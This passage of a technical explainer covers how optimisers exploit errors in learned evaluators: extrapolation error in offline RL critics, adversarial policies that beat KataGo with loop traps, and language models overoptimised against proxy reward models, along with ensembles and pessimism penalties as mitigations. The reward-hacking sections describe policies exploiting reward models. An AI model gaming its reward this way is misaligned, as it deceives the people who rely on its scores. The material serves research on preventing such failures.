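The Atari and TD3 agents kept acting while they learned, so they could test how much reward the actions they rated highest actually earned. An agent limited to a fixed dataset can't do this, and a second kind of error becomes more important. The critic gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Collecting more data on familiar actions would make their values more precise, but it wouldn't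 show what the missing actions do.

Two related problems affect even recorded actions. If a risky action appears only once in the data and happened to succeed that time, the critic learns that it always succeeds. Also, because training minimises the average error over the dataset, an action that makes up 0.1% of the data has little influence on the network, even if the new policy takes that action constantly.

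To see how much damage this does, they trained DDPG on Hopper from data that another DDPG agent had collected. The offline agent never acted in the simulator during training. They tried three kinds of data:

- everything a learning agent recorded over a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety
- the same stream of data that the other agent was learning from at that moment, with less noise
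- a million steps from a fully trained agent

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit.

The shared stream gives the cleanest comparison because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions. The other, offline agent did much worse in every trial, while the values of the agent in control stayed stable. This is strong evidence that neither the algorithm nor the amount of data was at fault; the offline agent lacked data about its own choices.

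Expert data rarely includes the results of bad actions. Although copying the expert would have been enough, the offline agent soon moved to actions the expert never took and failed to learn. Even the noisy, more varied data didn't prevent the problem.

The failure also occurs when actions are discrete. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested standard methods on fixed data from a single policy in several Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. The methods did worse than the policy that had produced the data. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

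### One state and two actions

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) traces this instability to targets that use the values of actions outside the data. The resulting error, which the paper calls *bootstrapping error*, accumulates from one Bellman update to the next. A problem with a single state is enough to show how this happens.

The state has two actions, a and b. Both lead back to the same state with a reward of 0, so both are worth 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and the dataset contains only a. Each Q-learning update is then

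Q(a) ← 0 + 0.99 × max(Q(a), Q(b))

The data never provide a target for Q(b). If the values were in a table, Q(b) would keep its initial value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that Q-learning from a fixed dataset learns the correct values for an altered problem, in which every unrecorded action ends the task and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. Starting the table at 0 would be safe here.

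A neural network has no separate entry for b. The two actions share most of the network's parameters, so raising Q(a) usually raises Q(b) too. Suppose the network always rates b 0.1 above a. Starting from Q(a) = 0, the first update gives 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, the second gives 0.99 × 0.199 = 0.197, and so on. The value stops rising when

Q(a) = 0.99 × (Q(a) + 0.1)

which gives Q(a) = 9.9. An error of 0.1 about an action that nobody took has become an error of 9.9 about the one action in the data.

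Suppose instead that the network rates b 2% above a. Each update then multiplies Q(a) by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, so any positive value grows without limit. If the gap were less than about 1%, the discount would outweigh it and Q(a) would shrink towards 0. The table shows Q(a) in both cases. The second starts from 0.01 because a value of 0 would never change.

| Updates | b rated 0.1 above a | b rated 2% above a |
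|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 172 |
| 2,000 | 9.9 | about 3 million |

The first problem would not show up in the training error. At Q(a) = 9.9, the two sides of the update are equal, so the squared error on the dataset is zero and training would appear to converge normally. In the second case, the exploding values are at least visible.

Underrating an action does not do the same damage. If the network rates b 0.1 below a, the maximum is still the value of a, and Q(a) stays at 0. But the agent would miss out if b were really the better action.

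In real networks, the gap between two actions varies, and with many states the errors can partly cancel. The example still shows that an overrated action can corrupt the values of recorded actions, even when the data about those actions are perfect.

### Why trying the action helps

An agent that could act would choose b, since b has the higher rating. It would receive a reward of 0 and return to the same state, and that transition would go into the dataset. From then on, Q(b) would have its own target, 0.99 × max(Q(a), Q(b)).

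Both targets are now 1% below the higher of the two values. If the network can fit both, each round of updates lowers that higher value by 1%. A value of 10 falls below 0.1 after 459 rounds and continues towards 0. The growing values in the second case would shrink in the same way, because the network could no longer fit the data while keeping b 2% above a.

Fujimoto and colleagues compare this process to "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a deliberate exploration strategy. But overestimation doesn't always help exploration. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that an exploration bonus goes to actions whose values are uncertain, whereas maximisation bias can inflate values the agent has already updated and has no particular reason to check.

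An offline agent also overrates untried actions, but it can't try them to correct their values. If the dataset contains action a but not action b, more passes through it only repeat the same update, and more recordings of a add no information about b. Q(b) would be the same even if b led to a crash, and the agent would find out only after deployment. To prevent this, an algorithm has to restrict which actions are used to compute the target or lower the values of actions that the data don't support.

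### Searching against a trained critic

Even if a critic learns sensible values for the recorded actions, it may overrate others. An optimiser that searches the whole range of actions when the agent acts can then find the overrated ones.

Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Agnostic RL*, tested this by using the cross-entropy method (CEM) to search for the actions with the highest Q. CEM started from random actions and repeatedly sampled new candidates around the best ones so far. The critic was trained with Cal-QL, which already lowers high ratings for actions outside the data. The tasks included a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and a robot arm in a kitchen. After offline training, the agents that used CEM scored at or near 0. They improved with practice but stayed well below the paper's own method.

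On one kitchen dataset, which contained complete demonstrations of the task, Mark and colleagues compared the predicted values of CEM's actions with the returns that followed. At the start of practice, the predictions were far above the returns. They were even higher than later in training, when the agent performed much better.

That critic predicted probabilities over a fixed range of returns, so it couldn't output a value outside the range. An ordinary critic without this limit, trained on another kitchen dataset, overestimated returns much more. All rewards in this setup were 0 or negative, so no real return could be positive, yet the predicted values reached large positive numbers.

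Bounding the critic's output stops values from exploding but doesn't put the actions in the right order. If the range ends at 0 and the critic rates a useless action just below 0, the optimiser will still choose it over a good action rated −20. This fits the results, since the CEM agents began near 0 in the kitchen even with the bounded critic.

The paper's own method, PA-RL, draws 32 actions from a policy trained on the data, keeps the ten with the highest Q and improves each with up to ten small gradient steps. On the dataset with complete demonstrations, it scored 59 before practice and 90 afterwards. CEM also did better when it started from a pretrained policy's actions, and it caught up with PA-RL on several tasks during practice. The starting point evidently explains much of the earlier failure.

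It didn't help enough on CALVIN, a tabletop task that the robot has to learn from camera images, where PA-RL still performed 172% better. Mark and colleagues suspect that CEM's averaging causes this. If half the recorded operators reach around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average of these two good actions is to reach straight into the obstacle, which no operator did in the data.

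### Gradients at unfinished actions

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using the same critic on simulated robot and puzzle tasks. The policy imitates recorded behaviour. It turns random numbers into an action over ten steps, so the intermediate results are partly noise. The critic was trained only on finished actions.

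One method follows the critic's gradient at each of these unfinished actions, where the critic's ratings have no support in the data. This produced actions with higher predicted values than any other method, including *best-of-N*, which draws several finished actions from the policy and takes the one with the highest Q. But the actions were the farthest from the recorded ones and worked less well, with an average success rate of about 44% over 20 tasks.

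The paper's own method, QGF, first estimates the final action the policy will produce, then takes the critic's gradient at that action. It reached lower predicted values but succeeded about 53% of the time. Best-of-N with 16 samples did slightly better but used much more compute. Selecting between these methods by predicted value would have meant picking the wrong one.

This critic learned only from recorded actions, and its training targets never included the value of an unrecorded action, so the runaway updates in the one-state example can't explain the result. Its ratings away from the data were still wrong, and following its gradient at unfinished actions was enough to exploit those errors.

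More cautious methods didn't always do better. In a separate set of harder tasks, where the agent has to reach a specified goal, using the gradient at unfinished actions beat QGF on the easiest environment, though QGF was best on the more difficult ones. A method that took only a few small gradient steps from a single finished action stayed close to that imitated action, which left little room to improve on it, and succeeded about 12% of the time on the original 20 tasks.

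### Choosing among familiar actions

The random search in the kitchen had a poor starting point because the robot has nine joints. If the recorded movements cover half of each joint's permitted range, they fit into 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, of the space of possible actions. A random search therefore begins almost entirely outside the data, and only the critic's ratings can bring it back.

Best-of-N uses the critic only to choose among actions that the policy proposes. Suppose one in a thousand of these is an unfamiliar action that the critic greatly overrates. With 16 samples, the chance of drawing at least one such action is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so the agent can't choose one more often than that, however highly the critic rates it. A thorough enough search over all actions will find the overrated action every time.

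The protection weakens as the number of samples grows. With 1,000 samples, the chance rises to 63%. The agent can still pick overrated actions among the familiar ones, although the critic's errors there should be smaller. If the policy almost never proposes the best action, 16 samples will rarely include it, even when the critic rates it correctly.

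## What do attacks on Go programs and over-optimised reward models show?

Most of the world models and critics described so far learned from modest datasets, so a much better evaluator might have no errors worth exploiting. Researchers have tested this on a Go program that plays far better than any human and on models that predict which chatbot answers people will prefer.

### How KataGo chooses a move

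In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The program KataGo has a neural network with two main outputs. The policy output suggests moves, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from a position, so it is a learned value function. Before each move, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* explains that the value output lets KataGo search without playing every continuation to the end of the game.

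KataGo learned from about 57 million games against itself. Without any search it plays like a weak professional, and with more than about 128 search visits per move it is stronger than any human.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, and used it to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so it first played early versions, then stronger ones, then versions that searched more.

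The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass early and then passing too, which ended the game. In 250 test games, KataGo's network predicted after KataGo's last move that it would win by 135 points on average, but it lost by 86 when the adversary passed. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

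Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. The adversary got KataGo to build a closed loop of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

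| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and amateurs beat it. Its training took 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, though a version trained with about half that amount already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

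People can use the same trick. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot, then won again after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Kang (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in a match that July.

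### Why more search did not remove the error

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 50,000 visits it found a winning move in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

The adversary in those games had trained against at most 256 visits. Further training against deeper searches taught it to set traps that take longer to close. The average distance from KataGo's last chance to the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations. If five moves are worth considering at every turn, there are 15,625 ways to play the next six moves and 390,625 ways to play the next eight. (KataGo's search concentrates on promising moves, so the real numbers differ.)

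A search that stops before the capture relies on the network's value for the position it has reached, and the network still rates the loop as safe. Considering more positions doesn't average out this error, because the same loop appears in nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and let it search each with 1 billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five. An unlimited search would eventually find the right move, but no feasible amount was enough here.

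The error probably comes from a lack of data. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that Go networks struggle to judge such loops, which are very rare in normal games. The network may have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe that works on ordinary groups but fails on large loops.

### Trying to harden Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo version using only 32 visits. But after more training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

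In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. For the first alternative, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often attackers trained against each defence won. The 27% figure is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the institute that led the work.

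| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from trap positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Starting from trap positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Starting from trap positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version had trained on positions from the attacks that beat its predecessor, but a new attacker beat it with a larger, longer loop. Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to loops, getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper searches.

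In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker more than 95% of the time. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker outside these rounds, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. It beat the defended program in 81% of games at 512 visits, again with a loop, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made attacks harder, but the network still did not evaluate loops correctly in general.

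The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. This makes it unlikely that the convolutional network is the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays itself may never learn what a different opponent would do. They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The obstacle is finding those attacks, since training the attackers in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

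### What carries over to planners

In Go, an outside opponent learned from the real results of about a million games to steer towards positions where KataGo's estimate was wrong. A planner doesn't have real results to guide its search, and it finds errors only because some of them raise the prediction.

KataGo's own search favoured positions that the program rated highly throughout its 57 million training games, and training on the results corrected many of its mistakes. People had also used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had previously exploited these weaknesses. We therefore can't infer from the Go results how often a planner's own value function will mislead it, especially if the planner keeps learning from the outcomes of its choices.

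The attacks on Go programs show that an evaluator can be superhuman on ordinary positions and still be more than 99% confident in a judgement that is worse than a beginner's. Retraining on the known failures left similar errors that new attackers could find, much as retrained world models still had errors that a new search could reach.

### Optimising a language model against a reward model

Language models can have this problem without an outside opponent, because engineers optimise them directly against a learned evaluator. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Alternatively, they leave the language model unchanged and use *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

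Measuring how far the scores depart from real preferences would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold score as the true reward. After normalisation, both scores averaged 0 for the starting language model, and the gold score had a standard deviation of 1.

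The *KL divergence* measures how far the optimised model has moved from the starting model. For each of many answers sampled from the optimised model, we divide the answer's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. If every answer the optimised model gives is ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

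With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the true reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the true reward initially rises at a rate of α, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero.

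The table shows an example with α = 1, β = 0.25 and a proxy score assumed to rise by 1.2 per unit of d. The assumed rise is linear because the real proxy scores eventually grew roughly in a straight line. These numbers are illustrative, not fitted.

| Answers sampled, n | d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
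| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at 147 samples, but the proxy score does not show where this peak is. By d = 4, or about 24 million samples, the chosen answers would be no better than a single answer picked at random.

With reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 0.52 and β = 0.2, it reaches 0.99 when d is about 5 and falls back to 0 when d is about 13.5. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n does for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

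"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the results well.

### Why the true reward eventually falls

The optimizer's curse explains why the proxy score exceeds the true reward, but not why the true reward falls with more optimisation. If true rewards and proxy errors are independent and normally distributed, an answer's expected true reward is a fixed fraction of its proxy score (the k from the shrinkage formula), so more optimisation would raise the expected true reward.

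A fall in answer quality requires a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall comes from out-of-distribution answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to prefer length itself. Optimisation then produces longer and longer answers, well past the point where length improves them.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could move further from its starting point before the true reward fell. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. Adding a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It limited the loss of true reward but did not increase the true reward at any given distance, though this result may depend on the training settings.

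Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't make it exploit the reward model more. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly identical. But this compares only two sizes, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) mentions reinforcement learning tasks in which more capable policies exploited a flawed reward and less capable ones did not.

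New preference labels collected during training should help, just as new data corrects a world model. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a final true reward βd ln k higher than with one stage. In the reinforcement learning example, the predicted true reward at d = 10 is 0.6 with one stage and 3.4 with four. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

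### How the result has held up

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but the rise and fall has since appeared with other methods too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The general shape of the curve is therefore better established than the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

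More recent papers still treat over-optimisation as an unsolved problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes it as especially likely when reward models are too small or have little training data, which agrees with the original experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the work of Gao and colleagues the closest experimental precedent for its own, but notes that they found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. An engineer therefore can't use their formulas to calculate how many more comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

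The gold model also leaves out errors in human judgement. People sometimes prefer answers that only look correct, and a proxy that predicted those preferences perfectly would still reward those answers. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels, so real training could go wrong even where the gold score is still rising.

### Ensembles of reward models

Separately trained reward models should make different mistakes, so several together might be harder to exploit than one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious ways of combining their scores that Coste and colleagues tested. One uses the lowest score. The other takes the average score and subtracts an amount proportional to the variance.

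Say three reward models rate three answers, and the second rule subtracts half the variance:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2, 1.0, 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| C | 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.03 |

If A and B are the only candidates, the plain average picks B because one model gives it a very high score, while both cautious rules pick A. If C, a bad answer that all three models overrate, is also a candidate, every rule picks C.

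*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the cautious rules substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when some of the preference labels were wrong. Ensembles are well suited to wrong labels because each model is likely to respond to the noise somewhat differently.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a language model against one reward model might not improve its score under another trained on the same data. The data evidently leave much of the scoring undetermined, and where they do, the first model's scores are partly accidental. Ensembles of reward models reduced this problem both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among sampled answers.

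Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, which engineers then fine-tune on preferences. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Even so, some kinds of reward hacking still occurred because all the members made similar errors.

Adding more members can't fix this. If each member's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of M members has an error variance of

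σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

If the members' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the error from σ to 0.77σ, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 0.71σ. Pretraining each member separately lowers ρ but takes far more compute than fine-tuning. *UMM-RM* lists ensembles that need less compute, but their members share most of one network, which probably makes their errors more alike.

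Disagreement may also be a poor guide to where a reward model needs more data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which answers people should compare next. This method worked no better than choosing at random.

### How many answers is it safe to sample?

Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the loss from best-of-n sampling can grow with the number of samples, n, even though every answer comes from the original language model. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers. In the worst case, the loss is at least a constant times ε√n, until it reaches a ceiling.

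This happens when the errors are concentrated in a rare answer. Suppose the reward model rates everything correctly except for one bad answer, which the language model gives with probability 1/n. If the reward model overrates that answer by ε√n, the mean squared error is (1/n) × (ε√n)² = ε². A test on ordinary answers would show the same small error whatever n is. But best-of-n has about a 63% chance of drawing the bad answer, and it picks that answer whenever it appears.

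With ε = 0.05, the overrated answer can be worse than it looks by 0.2 with 16 samples, by 0.5 with 100, and by 1, the whole range of rewards, with 400. The corresponding expected losses are about 0.13, 0.32 and 0.63.

This is much worse than the limit for plans with independent, normally distributed errors, which grows only with √(ln n). Going from 9,000 candidates to 36,000 raises that limit by only about 7%, but it doubles √n. An evaluator's average error doesn't show which case applies, because it can be the same whether the errors are small and common or large and rare.

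The simplest precaution is to limit n, the number of samples. In this example, 16 samples keep the possible overrating to 0.2, and halving the reward model's error would allow four times as many for the same risk. Ranking each answer by its lowest score from an ensemble of reward models could allow more samples, but only if at least one model scores the rare answer correctly.

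## How do uncertainty penalties work, and what do they guarantee?

Limiting the number of samples makes an agent less likely to pick an overrated option, but also less likely to find a good one. An uncertainty penalty is more selective because it lowers an option's score more when there is less data about that option.

### Choosing by the lower bound

Suppose an engineer must choose between two options with rewards between 0 and 1. Option A has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 trials, and option B has averaged 0.9 over 4. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, the average of n independent trials has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true mean by more than √(ln 20 / 2n). This margin is about 0.04 for A and 0.61 for B. Subtracting it from each average gives lower bounds of about 0.56 and 0.29, so an engineer who goes by the lower bound chooses A. If B still averaged 0.9 after 14 trials, its lower bound would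 rise to about 0.57, and the engineer would switch to B.

This rule is the simplest form of pessimism. Unlike shrinkage, it needs no prior, but the planner must know the size of the errors. In the earlier example with 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar plans, subtracting two standard errors lowers the best familiar estimate from 1.25 to 1.05 and the best unfamiliar one from 2.51 to 0.51. The planner therefore picks a familiar plan.

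The rule comes with a guarantee, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe as folklore. Assume that every average is within its margin of the truth, in either direction. Then

true value of the chosen option ≥ its lower bound ≥ lower bound of the best option ≥ true value of the best option − 2 × the best option's margin.

The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best option, however uncertain the others are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a version of Hoeffding's inequality that covers errors in both directions and replaces ln 20 with ln 40. The engineer then loses at most 0.09 if A is truly the best option. If B is the best, the limit is 1.36, which is useless because rewards can't exceed 1.

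All the margins have to hold at once, so they must widen, though only slowly, as the number of options grows. For 1,000 options, margins about 1.7 times as wide as for a single option keep the chance that any of them fails at 5%.

### Penalties over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the rule to sequences of actions. Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, applies to a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It starts at the last step and works backwards, computing for every state and action

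Q(s,a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s,a).

The algorithm keeps each Q between 0 and the most reward still available. The value of a state is its highest Q, and the algorithm uses that value to calculate Q for the step before. The penalty Γ(s,a) is a bound on the error of the estimate before the penalty is subtracted. If the algorithm stores its estimates in a table, Γ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the data contain that action in that state. Algorithms that explore online often add the same quantity as a bonus so that the agent tries uncertain actions, whereas Jin and colleagues subtract it.

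Their central result limits the loss, meaning the difference in real return between the best policy and the learned one:

loss ≤ 2 × (the expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path in the real environment).

Suppose the best route has 13 steps and Γ = 1/√N (the real formula has larger constants). If the data contain each step 10,000 times, the loss is at most 2 × 13 × 0.01 = 0.26. With 100 recordings of each step, the limit is 2.6. Recordings of the rest of the room don't affect the limit. The data only have to cover one good policy, a condition theorists call *single-policy coverage*, whereas earlier guarantees typically required data on every state and action that any policy might reach.

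The learned policy can therefore be much better than the behaviour in the data. If one in a hundred recorded trips goes through the door and the rest wander, a million trips contain 10,000 good ones, and the bound is the same as for 10,000 trips by an expert.

But the guarantee is useless if the data don't cover the best path. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably improve on the existing policy when the data completely miss the states that the target policy visits. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in *linear* problems, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. For every algorithm, there is some linear problem where its loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best path. Their upper bound is larger only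 by a factor that depends on the number of features, the horizon and a logarithm.

### Why the proof needs valid error bounds

The proof splits the loss into estimation errors along the learned policy's path and errors along the best policy's path. Unbiased errors along the learned policy's path would average out if the policy didn't depend on them. But the algorithm chose this policy for its high estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies there. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*.

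Subtracting a valid Γ makes every one-step estimate at most the true value, so errors along the learned policy's path can no longer add to the loss. Along the best policy's path, an estimate may now be too low by up to 2Γ, because the original may already have been too low by up to Γ. Summing these 2Γ terms along the best policy's path gives the bound.

This argument holds only if Γ is large enough at every state, action and step simultaneously. A penalty that is too small for even one action in a million is unsafe, because the search is likely to find that action if the model greatly overrates it. Good average accuracy isn't enough, just as it isn't for the worst-case error δ in the simulation lemma.

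A very large Γ would satisfy the condition, but it would make the bound useless and the policy too cautious. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two penalties for problems with finitely many states and actions. The Hoeffding penalty is roughly H/√n, which allows for the largest possible variation in the later reward. The other replaces H with the standard deviation of that reward, estimated from the data. If H = 100, n = 400 and the standard deviation is 2, the penalties are about 5 and 0.1, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Both are valid, but an agent using the first will avoid many good actions that it has enough data to judge.

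Valid bounds are harder to find when the reward is learned. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) points out that errors in a reward learned from people's choices carry over into the value estimates, so Γ has to cover both sources of error. The paper constructs such a penalty and proves that the loss still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

These guarantees don't cover the large neural networks that most planners use. In their November 2026 monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues concentrate on finite problems and note that sharp, complete results exist only in relatively basic settings. Engineers could treat the last layer of a neural network as the "known features" and use the formulas for linear problems, but Steier warns that this can produce misleading confidence. He suggests fitting value functions to the features and checking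 whether the two sides of the Bellman equation disagree more on held-out data as the horizon grows.

### Penalising imagined rewards

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, brought the idea to neural world models. MOPO follows MBPO, the method that trains a policy on short imagined rollouts from recorded states, but it learns offline and replaces the reward with

r − λu(s,a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

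In the theory, u(s,a) is an upper bound on the share of next-state probability that the model misplaces, and λ is γ times the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99. Misplacing 1% of the probability at one step then costs 0.99, because a wrong next state could affect up to 100 units of later reward. With this penalty, a policy's return in the model can't exceed its real return. Yu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's real return is at least

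J(π) − 2λε(π)

for every policy π, where J(π) is the real return of π and ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along its imagined rollouts. If π is the policy that produced the data, ε should be small, so the learned policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

The practical version of MOPO doesn't meet these conditions. Each member of its ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and leave λ for the user to set.

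The table shows normalised D4RL scores, averaged here over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each of the 12 tasks, the MBPO and MOPO scores are averages over six training runs.

| Data | Imitation | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 4.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| medium | 23.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| medium-replay | 20.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| medium-expert | 51.4 | 24.4 | 43.9 |

MOPO beat MBPO in 11 of the 12 tasks, though many of the scores varied widely between runs. The exception was Hopper with medium-expert data, where imitation scored 111.9, MBPO 56.0 and MOPO 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it. On the medium data, a model-free method that keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour averaged 53.0, compared with 29.4 for MOPO. Yu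 and colleagues suspect that those data contain too little variety for the model to generalise.

The penalty helped more in a task that required new behaviour. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a four-legged body learning to run forward and changed the reward so that the body had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. Under the new reward, the best recorded run scored 2,312, while MOPO averaged 2,531 and MBPO averaged 14. In a similar task, where a running body had to learn to jump, the best recording scored 1,809, while MOPO averaged 4,017 and MBPO averaged 2,971. A penalty that kept the policy strictly within the data would have ruled out these gains over the recorded runs.

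### How large should the penalty be?

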